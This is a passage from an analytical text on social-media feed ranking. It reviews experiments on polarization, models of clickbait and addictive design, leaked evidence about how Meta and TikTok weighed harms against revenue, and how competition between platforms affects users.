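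Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts people followed. About 12 percent of those who switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8 percent of those who stayed on newest-first. People then keep following such accounts after they leave the ranked feed. The newest-first feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

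A newest-first feed can reflect the ranking algorithm's influence long after a user switches to it. Someone who discovers ten activists through the ranked feed and follows them all will still see their posts after switching. Removing the algorithm therefore doesn't give a long-time user the feed she would have had without it.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Guess and colleagues may have found no political effect from turning off ranked feeds because participants still followed the same accounts. Those participants had used ranked feeds for years before the experiment, and users on X whose ranking was turned off showed no political effect either. Leaving a platform also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, and Gauthier and colleagues note that a 2018 experiment in which people quit Facebook did reduce political polarization.

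Another explanation is that the people who chose newest-first were already different. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The researchers got the same results after adjusting for such traits, but people who choose to turn off an algorithm may also respond to it differently in ways a survey doesn't capture. Only 1,206 people took part in the half of the experiment that switched the algorithm on, so the asymmetry needs testing on other platforms.

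The studies also measured different things at different times. In the Milli audit, people reported how they felt about the other side right after reading a tweet, while Guess and colleagues asked about general attitudes over several months. Real annoyance at a tweet can fade within days. Party loyalty and dislike of opponents usually last a lifetime, whereas views on a recent criminal investigation are easier to change. The Meta and X experiments agree on affective polarization, since neither found that replacing the whole ranking changed it. Piccardi and colleagues did find a change, but they removed nearly all the hostile posts, which no newest-first feed does.

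Results also depend on the platform and the year. Facebook in late 2020 was running emergency measures against misinformation, and X in 2023 had a new owner and a more political audience. Firms keep changing their algorithms, so no single experiment can measure the effect of "the algorithm".

Sceptics still have a reasonable case given these results. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed research on misinformation and argue that the average person sees little false or inflammatory content, and that most exposure occurs among a narrow fringe who seek it out. They reject the common view that algorithms are largely responsible for this exposure. Piccardi and colleagues found much more hostile content, a tenth of the feed, but they had chosen people who saw a fair amount of politics, and they counted many posts that weren't false.

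If the fringe accounts for most of the exposure, a feed may hardly change the average user's opinions. It could still seriously harm others if it encourages a few people to threaten an election official. None of these experiments was large enough to detect such an effect, and surveys of users' attitudes would not measure the harm to the official.

### What creators learn to write

Like the A/B tests described earlier, these experiments can't show how ranking changes what people write, because they altered only a few thousand feeds.

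Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study this with a model in which creators compete to have the platform show their post. Each creator chooses how much quality (q) and how much sensationalism (g) to put in. Both raise engagement, but readers like quality and dislike sensationalism. In the simplest version,

engagement = q + g

value to the reader = q − g/t + a

cost to the creator = q + cg

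Here t is the reader's tolerance for sensationalism, a is the value of a post that took no effort, and c is the effort that sensationalism takes relative to quality. Because c is less than 1, creators can get engagement with less effort through sensationalism than through quality. A creator gains 1 when their post is shown. The platform shows the post with the most engagement, but a reader will ignore any post whose value to her is below zero.

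Suppose t is 1, a is 0.2 and sensationalism takes almost no effort. A careful writer produces a post with quality 0.5 and no sensationalism, which gets engagement of 0.5 and is worth 0.7 to the reader. A rival writes an equally good post and adds 0.7 of sensationalism. This post gets engagement of 1.2, so the platform shows it, although it is worth nothing to the reader. To win on quality alone, the careful writer would have to put in more than 1.2 of effort for a reward of 1.

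With two creators, the model has an equilibrium in which neither can do better by changing strategy. It depends on how the platform ranks.

| The platform ranks by | Average quality of the post shown | Average sensationalism | Average value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Engagement | 0.67 | 0.87 | about 0 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking posts by engagement can be worse for users than choosing posts at random. Under random choice, nobody bothers to write well. Creators competing for engagement do write better posts, but they can also add so much sensationalism that readers are barely willing to look. Immorlica and colleagues also prove that, once creators have adapted, engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality would.

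The model predicts that good posts will tend to be more sensational than bad ones, because readers tolerate more sensationalism from a post that offers them something of value. Immorlica and colleagues found this pattern in the tweets from the Milli audit. That supports the model, but other things could cause the same correlation, and the data don't show that anyone wrote differently because of the ranking.

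Making sensationalism more expensive doesn't necessarily improve quality. In the example, if sensationalism cost half as much as quality, the highest quality a creator competing for engagement could afford would fall from 1 to 0.6, because keeping up with rivals would use up the rest of the budget. The researchers suggest that platforms might get better posts by being open about what they reward, which makes tricks like sensationalism cheaper. But in this example readers would gain nothing from the higher quality, because creators would add more sensationalism to match.

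Ranking by quality is hard because a platform can't observe quality directly. The model assumes that readers can judge a post before they open it. Successful clickbait prevents this, so real readers may be worse off than if they had seen nothing.

If creators respond to ranking in this way, comparisons with a newest-first feed understate the effect of ranking, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, because the newest posts also come from people who have learned what gets engagement. Someone who avoids the ranked feed, or who only reads a politician's posts when a newspaper quotes them, would still be reading posts written to do well in that feed.

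## What the firms knew and what safer ranking cost them

By 2019, Facebook had evidence that its feed was changing what people wrote. In an internal report that year, its researchers noted complaints from political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India that a recent ranking change had "forced them to skew negative", according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. Once a firm's staff have found a harm like this, leaving the feed unchanged is a decision rather than a mistake.

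Outsiders know about some of these decisions from documents that employees leaked or plaintiffs obtained through lawsuits. This record is partial, because lawyers quote the pages that help their case and leakers copy what alarms them. Any large company also has many warnings on file that came to nothing, so a worried message from one employee is weak evidence of what the company believed. Test results, launch conditions and spending limits are stronger evidence, because managers acted on them.

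### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018, with engagement falling, Facebook rebuilt its feed to promote what it called meaningful social interactions. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists the points Facebook gave to each type of response.

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invite | 5 |
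| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the people involved knew each other. Before this adjustment, a 1 percent chance of a significant comment counted as much as a 30 percent chance of a like.

Facebook had reasons for these numbers. Nieman Lab reported that people were talking to each other less on the site, and that the company took an emoji reaction as a sign that a post had made a stronger impression than a like. Facebook also surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful and used the answers to tune the formula, according to the American television station KEYT. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

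One Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in "more spam/abuse/clickbait inadvertently", and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*. Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) reports that internal researchers also found publishers and political parties turning to outrage because it drew comments and reactions. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told a senior Facebook official in 2018 that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content".

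The company's surveys of users showed little sign of trouble. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects public and leaked evidence, following a workshop with staff from seven platforms. In one Facebook test it cites, the new formula raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5 percent. In another, a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and a group kept off it for six months. If the main damage was to public discussion, surveys about users' own lives would have missed most of it.

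Facebook adopted some fixes. It eventually cut the value of an angry reaction to zero, which had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. In 2021 it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. But Mark Zuckerberg resisted some of the changes his staff proposed because he worried that people would engage less with Facebook, according to Newser's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

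According to Canal Meio, Facebook spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company had tested several versions of the system before launch and done significant research, and that its goal was to improve people's experience.

The weight on angry reactions seems to have been a mistake even from Facebook's point of view, since the company detected no loss when it removed it. Zuckerberg's resistance to the proposals is harder to excuse as a mistake, because by then the staff had described the harm and he objected to the engagement Facebook would lose by reducing it. Whether he was wrong depends on how much each proposal would have reduced engagement and how much good it would have done.

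### The deactivation study that Meta stopped

In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of the effects of leaving Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the research without publishing it. The study became public in November 2025 through court filings by American school districts suing Meta (The National, *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, 2025).

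According to the filings, Meta said internally that an "existing media narrative" had influenced the participants' answers. One researcher disagreed in private, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media's Mental Health Impact* reports that another employee compared keeping quiet about the results to what the tobacco industry had done.

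Meta replied that the method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study was a pilot to test whether the researchers could overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better after quitting because they expected to. He said the pilot failed to do this, "and that is the reason this study did not continue" (quoted in Legal Reader).

Stone's objection is serious. It also applies, to a lesser degree, to the larger deactivation study that Meta joined the same year, which still found a small improvement among people who left Facebook. That study appeared only in 2025, so the public had neither result for about five years. Meta could have published the pilot and explained its weaknesses.

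Like other deactivation studies, Project Mercury provides little evidence about ranking, but it provides more about how Meta handled unwelcome findings. We can't tell from the employees' remarks how large the effect was, or whether the executives who ended the study had good scientific advice.

### Scam advertising and the revenue limit

The clearest figures on what Meta would pay to prevent harm concern advertisements. In late 2025, Reuters published a series of articles based on internal documents from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles in full.

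In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 percent of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year. Because Meta's software personalised ads, anyone who clicked on a scam ad was likely to see more of them.

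Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95 percent chance that the advertiser is committing fraud. Among advertisers at that threshold, there are 19 frauds for every honest business. Banning them all makes sense if losing the honest business does no more damage than letting the 19 frauds continue. Someone who had lost their savings to one of the frauds would set the threshold much lower, but a firm that considered only its own revenue could easily set it this high, because it loses money from every ban, including bans of frauds.

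Meta charges advertisers it suspects of fraud more to win an ad auction if they fall below the threshold. Stone said tests of these "penalty bids" showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Meta still earns more from each suspect ad it sells.

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," its manager wrote. Over six months, Meta earned about $3.5 billion from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. Even if the team had blocked no honest advertisers, the limit would have let it remove less than 4 percent of that revenue.

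Staff also compared this revenue with the likely penalties. They expected fines of up to $1 billion, and one document from November 2024 concluded that the revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. Scammers must on average take more from their victims than they spend on ads, or they would stop advertising. If they spend $7 billion a year, annual fines of $1 billion would equal less than 15 percent of the victims' losses. Some of the flagged ads may be honest, and Meta has other reasons to fight scams, such as keeping users and reputable advertisers. But the document's comparison is almost exactly the firm's side of the test for when harmful delegation pays, with the expected fine in place of sH.

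Chinese companies spent over $18 billion on Meta's ads in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19 percent of that money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of the year. At that level of sales, the reduction would cost Meta about $1.8 billion a year, or roughly 1 percent of its revenue. After what one document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent.

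Stone disputed much of this. He said the documents gave a selective view, that the 10 percent estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and that the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He said Meta had cut user reports of scam ads by 58 percent in 18 months and had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. He also said the China team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Meta also planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams, gambling and banned goods from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 percent in 2027.

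Those targets show that Meta wanted less fraud on its platforms but was prepared to keep earning billions from ads that broke its rules while it gradually reduced them. That makes it difficult to call the remaining harm a mistake.

### TikTok's time limit

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a daily limit of 60 minutes for minors, who could easily bypass it or turn it off. An experiment found that the limit reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the figures come from internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by Kentucky, whose attorney general's office accidentally revealed the redacted passages in October 2024.

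According to the complaint, TikTok's three measures of success did not include reduced screen time but did include "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". An executive approved the screen-time limit on condition that it had little effect on the company's core metrics, and TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10 percent. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that, according to the complaint, the company did not revisit the issue after finding that the tool did little.

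In the digital addiction experiment, adults who could set limits that were hard to override cut their use by 16 percent. If a similar limit did as much for teenagers, the drop would exceed the 10 percent that TikTok was willing to accept. Defaults also matter. According to a 2021 Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 percent kept them hidden when the setting was on by default.

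TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", and that the company had introduced screen time limits voluntarily. The complaint's selection is certainly one-sided. A company might also have innocent reasons to review a feature that reduced use by a tenth, such as checking whether it was locking people out by mistake. But the same documents reportedly describe compulsive use as "rampant", and if TikTok wanted to reduce it, the company should have welcomed a larger drop in screen time.

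### Firms that gave up engagement

YouTube is a more encouraging case. In January 2019 it began to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those promoting miracle cures or a flat Earth. YouTube reported in *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) that, after more than 30 changes, Americans spent 70 percent less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure compares four weeks in September and October with a January baseline.

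YouTube probably gave up little, because borderline videos made up a fraction of 1 percent of American viewing time, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says Watch-Time On 'Borderline' Content By Non-Subscribers Has Dropped 70%*. YouTube was also responding to public criticism, and it did not release the underlying figures, according to the South China Morning Post. The 70 percent drop in watch time leaves out viewers who found the videos through searches or their own subscriptions.

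Pinterest took a larger risk. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, decided in about 2023 to put users' long-term well-being ahead of short-term engagement, and the company turned off social features for users under 16. Its shares fell by 26 percent, but Generation Z later made up more than 40 percent of its users, according to Fortune (2025). Pinterest's *Join us in signing the Inspired Internet Pledge* describes tuning the company's algorithms to favour positive kinds of engagement over clickbait and negative signals.

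Nobody knows how many young users Pinterest would have attracted without the policy, so its growth doesn't prove that the policy benefited the company. But Pinterest went ahead with the policy even though investors expected a loss.

### Ranking by quality

Many platforms already use signals besides engagement. Cunningham and colleagues define a quality score as one that depends on the post and not on who sees it, such as a rating of how informative the post is or how likely it is to be spam. Some platforms pay people to rate posts, and most train software to extend the ratings to the rest. High-quality posts often get less engagement, so when a firm promotes them, people tend to use its platform somewhat less at first.

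In two cases that loss turned into a gain. When YouTube demoted videos that its software classed as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was 0.5 percent lower after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook ran the opposite test by removing many of its quality scores from the feeds of randomly chosen users. The largest changes came from the scores for clickbait and for websites stuffed with ads. These users saw about 0.4 percent more posts than others after a month but were less active after two years.

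Clickbait wastes readers' time, so it makes sense that they slowly lose interest in a feed full of it. A post that entertains its readers while harming someone else may not drive anyone away, and demoting it could permanently reduce engagement.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using predicted survey answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook gave more weight to negative feedback, such as clicks on the X that hides a post. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent, and users were 3.3 percent more likely to find posts worth their time.

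These predictions are crude. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explained only about 4 percent of the variation. Several platforms said that a survey-based signal was associated with users staying longer, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Much of the evidence on quality also comes from company staff who could choose what to share. Two of them helped write the paper for Pinterest, which promotes this kind of ranking.

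Surveys also don't measure accuracy, and neither do other measures of what users want. Cristos Goodrow of YouTube pointed out in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that viewers may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore needs to judge the quality of news and science videos separately, and someone has to decide what counts as quality.

### Feeds built by researchers

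People use a platform less when it replaces engagement ranking with a newest-first feed. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site was 3 percent lower after ten days and still falling. In the 2020 election experiment, newest-first feeds reduced time spent over three months by an average of 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. In Twitter's long-running test, users with a newest-first feed saw 38 percent fewer posts a day, and the share of those posts that were close to abusive was 8 percent higher. All these figures appear in Cunningham and colleagues' review.

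A team led by William Brady has since tested other designs with 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, each participant saw one of three randomly assigned feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second showed the newest posts first, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly.

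The engagement feed contained roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election and nearly 80 percent more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* (2026) gives 57.3 percent for political posts alone after the election, so the higher figure presumably describes outrage. People with the engagement feed also thought their networks were more hostile to the other party. They misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, but the university's two summaries differ on whether they overestimated or underestimated it.

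The third feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The two summaries describe the feed's design differently. One says it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. In the other, Brady says that the team made no decisions about content and only evened out the influence of different users. If the algorithm did score toxicity directly, the lower toxicity shows that it worked as intended, but not that extreme users caused the problem.

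The choice of feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. That suggests a platform could adopt the third feed without losing much engagement, but the study covered two months on a left-leaning network, and its results may not hold for Facebook. People who enjoy a feed more also may not stay longer or see more ads.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) directly measured the time people spent on social media. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 Americans used Facebook, Reddit and X with a browser extension that could change what they saw. Some participants kept the platforms' normal ranking, and the rest got one of five alternatives. Two promoted "bridging" posts, which showed qualities like compassion and curiosity, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Another replaced political posts with ones that a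 language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. Of the remaining two, one added posts that challenged political stereotypes, and the other added news from 95 credible sources.

| Average effect of the five alternatives | Change |
|---|---|
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Dislike of the other party relative to one's own | −1.5 points out of 100 |
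| Index of positive experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |

At the advertising rates from the 2022 experiment on toxic posts, the lost time on Facebook would be worth about 54 cents per user a year. The increase on X is more surprising, because if X had already been using the ranking that keeps people longest, any change to it would have shortened their visits. Apparently it wasn't, so X could have had both a less divisive feed and longer visits.

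Results differed among the five feeds. The one that promoted bridging posts and demoted outrage reduced polarization without making people's experience significantly worse. Adding news also reduced polarization, but it made people's experience worse. None of the effects is large, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform changed its ranking, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write differently.

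### Which fixes pay for themselves

These cases suggest that the cost of safer ranking depends heavily on the harm and on how long the firm is willing to wait.

| Cost to the firm | Example | Measured or estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| No loss found | Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions | No effect on engagement |
| A loss now, a gain later | YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Viewing time fell 0.5 percent, then recovered and rose within three months |
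| A loss now, a gain later | Facebook demoted clickbait and ad-filled websites | Users without these demotions were more active after a month and less active after two years |
| Lost revenue | Meta cut scams and other banned ads from China | About $1.8 billion a year at 2024 sales |

A firm that cares only about profit should make the changes that don't reduce profit as soon as it finds them. It should also make changes that cause a temporary loss but bring users back more often, though it may miss the benefit. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A two-week test of YouTube's demotion would probably have shown only the loss.

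Other fixes lose money however long the firm waits. Reducing fraud may bring a platform some goodwill, but Meta told investors that its efforts against illicit ads "adversely affect our revenue". Hiding toxic posts may be another such fix, since the resulting drop in Facebook use showed no sign of reversing within six weeks.

### Wrong objective or the owner's choice

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a social media algorithm told to maximise clicks can learn to change people's tastes so that their clicks become easier to predict. He treats such feeds as an example of what goes wrong when a capable machine is given a fixed goal that leaves out most of what people care about. His remedy is to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and keep trying to learn it.

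Critics of the platforms reply that the objective was wrong for other people but worked for the firms, because a feed that holds attention earns its owner a great deal of money. Moehring and colleagues take a similar view. They acknowledge some technical barriers to better ranking, but think it remains rare mainly because the designers' incentives conflict with the interests of users and society.

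In 2023, Russell and Andrew Critch published a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, sorted partly by whether anyone intended or foresaw the harm. One class covers products that turn out worse than their makers expected. Another, which they call willful indifference, covers makers who knowingly allow widespread harm, such as mental illness and misinformation, as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence.

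The two diagnoses imply different responses when a firm learns of a harm. If the objective was a mistake, the firm should correct it, even at some cost. If the firm accepted the harm in exchange for revenue, it should adopt fixes only until they start to cost money. The records of Meta's scam enforcement and TikTok's time limit fit the second pattern, because managers at both firms reportedly decided in advance how large a loss they would tolerate.

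Facebook's 2018 formula seems to have damaged political debate more than the company expected. Its designers had surveyed users and tested several versions, although a few colleagues had doubts. After its own researchers documented the damage, the company protected engagement by resisting fixes, which looks much more like indifference than a mistake.

The wrong-objective reading still explains things that greed doesn't. Facebook gained nothing it could detect from rewarding angry reactions, and X's ranking seems to have made visits shorter than they could have been, so both firms were failing to get what they wanted from their algorithms. People within a company also know and believe different things. An engineer may know about a harm that the person with the power to stop it never hears about, or may describe it to executives who honestly doubt the evidence.

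YouTube's reduction of borderline videos is weak evidence for either reading, because either kind of firm might have made such a cheap change under public pressure. Pinterest is better evidence that some managers will risk a real loss, although Ready's bet was that healthier users would also be good for business.

A complete list of the changes a firm's staff proposed would be much more informative, especially if it included the expected cost of each change and the harm it would prevent. Anyone could then work out the most the firm had ever paid to prevent a given amount of harm to others. A firm gives other people's interests some weight if it regularly gives up $2 million to spare them $10 million of harm, and none if it rejects every such trade. Leaked documents can't provide this list, because proposals that executives reject make better news stories than those they quietly approve.

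## Whether competition between platforms limits or increases the harm

Competition may force a firm to give up revenue to spare its users if they can leave for something better. In most markets, a product that harms its users loses customers, so the firm bears some of the harm without a court or regulator getting involved. If feeds work the same way, competition would raise the internalized share. Some economists think feeds are harmful because the platforms have too few rivals, but others have built models in which competition makes feeds worse.

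### The case for more competition

In 2020, Fiona Scott Morton and David Dinielli set out a possible antitrust case against Facebook. They argued that Facebook's market power let it serve "addictive and exploitative content", which they counted as a loss of quality (quoted in Ichihashi and Kim, *Addictive Platforms*, 2022).

Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, explain how a platform can neglect its users and still keep them. People join an app because others already use it. A large app also collects more data, so it can recommend more engaging posts and sell better-targeted ads. A new app lacks both advantages, and people may stay on the old one even if they prefer the new one's design.

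Suppose an app is worth $10 a month to someone, and $6 of that comes from having her friends there. A new app with an equally good feed but none of her friends is worth only $4. The old app's feed can get worse by almost $6 a month before she has a reason to move. If a law required the two apps to exchange posts and messages, she could reach her friends from either one, and even a small drop in quality could make her switch.

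Cooper and Arnao argue that advertising makes this worse. Because the apps are free, a platform with little competition gains more from pleasing advertisers than from pleasing users. They describe the present market as "a sea of potato chip vendors, with few salad bars to come by". They think more rivals would force platforms to design for users, and that some people who now avoid social media would join a better service.

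The argument depends on users noticing a harm and connecting it with the feed. Competition for readers also would not protect people whom those readers enjoy seeing insulted.

### Rivalry for scarce attention

The economists Ichihashi and Kim show how competition between platforms can increase the harm to users even when users foresee it. In their model, each platform chooses how addictive to make its service, for example by adding intrusive notifications or infinite scrolling. A more addictive service is worth less to the user overall, but once she has joined, each extra minute is worth more to her. Habits can have this effect because someone used to a service needs more of it to feel as satisfied as before.

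The user first decides which services to join and then divides her time among them. Platforms earn money in proportion to the attention they get. In one version of the model, a service is worth

1 − e^−(a − d)

to a user who gives it attention a when its addictiveness is d. Each unit of attention also costs her 0.5, because she could have done something else with the time, and she has only a limited amount to give.

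Suppose the user has 0.6 units of attention and splits them evenly between two non-addictive services. If one service raises its addictiveness to 0.06, she still finds both worth joining, but she moves 0.03 units from the other service to this one, which now gets 10 percent more attention than before. When the other service copies the change, she goes back to an even split. Neither firm has gained anything, and she is worse off. The firms keep raising addictiveness until any further increase would make her drop one of them, at about 0.07.

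A monopolist has no rival to take attention from, so it gains nothing by making its service more addictive if the user already gives it all her available time. Solving the model for two amounts of attention shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether she has time to spare.

| Attention available | Number of services | Addictiveness of each | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | One | 0 | 0.15 |
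| 0.6 | Two | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

When the user has 1.0 units available, a monopolist lengthens her visits until she is barely willing to join. A rival protects her in this case, because she could drop the worse service and spend her time on the other. When she has only 0.6 units, she is better off with one service than with two, although two services without addictive features would be worth more to her (0.22) than any outcome in the table.

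Several findings suggest that attention is closer to the scarce case. People who left Instagram in the 2020 deactivation study spent all the freed time on other apps. When researchers hid toxic posts from social media users, some of the lost time went to websites where the posts were still visible, so a firm that is alone in cleaning up its feed can lose attention to its competitors. But the total time people spend on these platforms isn't fixed. EMARKETER's *How TikTok and YouTube helped Meta beat FTC antitrust case* puts the average American adult's daily use in 2023 at 19 minutes on TikTok, 38 on Meta's apps and 35 on YouTube, 92 in total. It forecasts 100 minutes in 2027, with all the growth on YouTube.

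Ichihashi and Kim prove that in their model, under a technical condition, users would do better if platforms acted together than if they competed, once there are enough platforms. If addictive features are expensive to develop, the platforms may all earn more under a shared limit too, although each would want to break it. A platform might therefore accept a restriction only if its rivals had to accept it as well.

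The result depends on people using several services at once. If each person could join only one, competing platforms would not make their services addictive, because they would have to persuade people to join before they could hold their attention. Another assumption in the model is that a monopolist leaves out addictive features when it gains nothing from them. This assumption is unnecessary if the features cost money.

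Subscriptions remove the incentive to prolong visits, since a firm that charges a fixed price earns nothing from longer ones. But Ichihashi and Kim show that users still prefer free, more addictive services when total attention is fixed and at least two firms compete, because subscription firms charge so much that users are left with less benefit than they get from the free services.

### Users who see the harm and users who don't

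*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) drops that model's assumption that everyone knows what they are getting into. In the paper's own model, an established platform (the incumbent) competes with a newer one (the entrant), and each chooses how much harmful content to show. Harmful content makes users worse off but keeps them on the platform longer. If both platforms show the same amount, every user benefits more from the incumbent, perhaps because it has better data.

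Some users are rational and consider the harm when they choose a platform. The rest are naive and ignore the harm, or find the platform more attractive because of it. Each user joins one platform or neither. A feed of only harmful content leaves people worse off than no social media, so rational users avoid it.

The platform therefore has to choose between more time from some users and less time from everyone. Suppose there is only one platform. A harmful ranking would hold naive users for 60 minutes a day but drive rational users away, while a mild ranking would hold everyone for 40 minutes. If n is the share of naive users, the harmful ranking yields more time when

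60n > 40,

or when more than two-thirds of users are naive. With 70 naive users out of 100, the harmful ranking brings in 4,200 minutes a day and the mild one 4,000. With 60 naive users, the harmful ranking brings in only 3,600. Even the mild ranking isn't kind to users, because a monopolist makes it just harmful enough that rational users barely stay.

The threshold equals the time users spend under the mild ranking divided by the time they spend under the harmful one, so it depends on how much time the harmful ranking adds. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, time on Facebook fell by 9.2 percent and ads seen fell by 27 percent. If every rational user refused to use the unfiltered feed, showing toxic posts would increase profit only if more than 91 percent of users were naive, based on time spent, or 73 percent, based on ads seen. Most rational users don't quit Facebook over toxic posts,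 so the true thresholds would be lower.

Nobody knows how many users are naive in this sense. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the model, cites evidence that up to 60 percent of social media users have self-control problems, just under the two-thirds in the example. But people can have trouble stopping and be aware of it. Participants in the digital addiction experiment underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day. People can also predict their screen time accurately and still overlook its effects on them.

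### How a rival can make the feed worse

An entrant gives rational users an alternative, so to keep them the incumbent has to make its feed milder than a monopolist would. Suppose the milder feed holds each user for only 30 minutes, and the incumbent's lead is big enough to keep all the naive users whatever the entrant does. The harmful ranking is then more profitable when 60n > 30, that is, when more than half of users are naive.

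| Share of naive users | Monopolist's feed | Incumbent's feed with a rival | Effect of the rival on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two-thirds | Harmful | Harmful | None |
| Just under two-thirds | Mild | Usually more harmful | Worse off |
| Less than half | Mild | Milder | Better off |

In the middle row, the rival makes rational users unprofitable to keep, so the incumbent mostly gives up on them and concentrates on naive users, who would have had a milder feed under a monopoly. Between one-half and two-thirds, neither firm has a single best choice, so in equilibrium both vary their feeds at random. Banchio and colleagues prove that competition harms users near the upper end of this range, but not throughout it.

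Surprisingly, they find that, with the same users and technology, people are better off when everyone joins the incumbent than when some join the entrant. Once the rational users have left, the incumbent has no reason to limit harmful content. Its feed becomes so bad that those users won't return, which lets the entrant make its own feed worse too. If the two groups separate completely, the entrant shows so much harmful content that its users are no better off than if they stayed offline.

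When the incumbent keeps all the users, it has to restrain itself because the rational ones could still leave for a competitor. This restraint protects users, but the protection ends if the rational users actually leave.

Helping the entrant therefore doesn't always help users. When very few people are rational, a better entrant keeps the extra value by showing its users more harmful content. In a numerical example where 10 percent of users are rational, the incumbent at first cuts harmful content to keep all users as the entrant's harmless posts improve. Past a certain point, the incumbent does better by exploiting naive users, so harmful content jumps and users' welfare drops.

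Teaching people about the harm works better in the model, but it can strengthen the incumbent. If most users are rational and the incumbent has a large lead, the incumbent makes its feed mild enough to attract them all, leaving the entrant with no users. Banchio and colleagues warn that this could later discourage innovation and new entrants. They also suggest that Australia's ban on social media for under-16s might improve adults' feeds, since it could raise the share of users who are rational.

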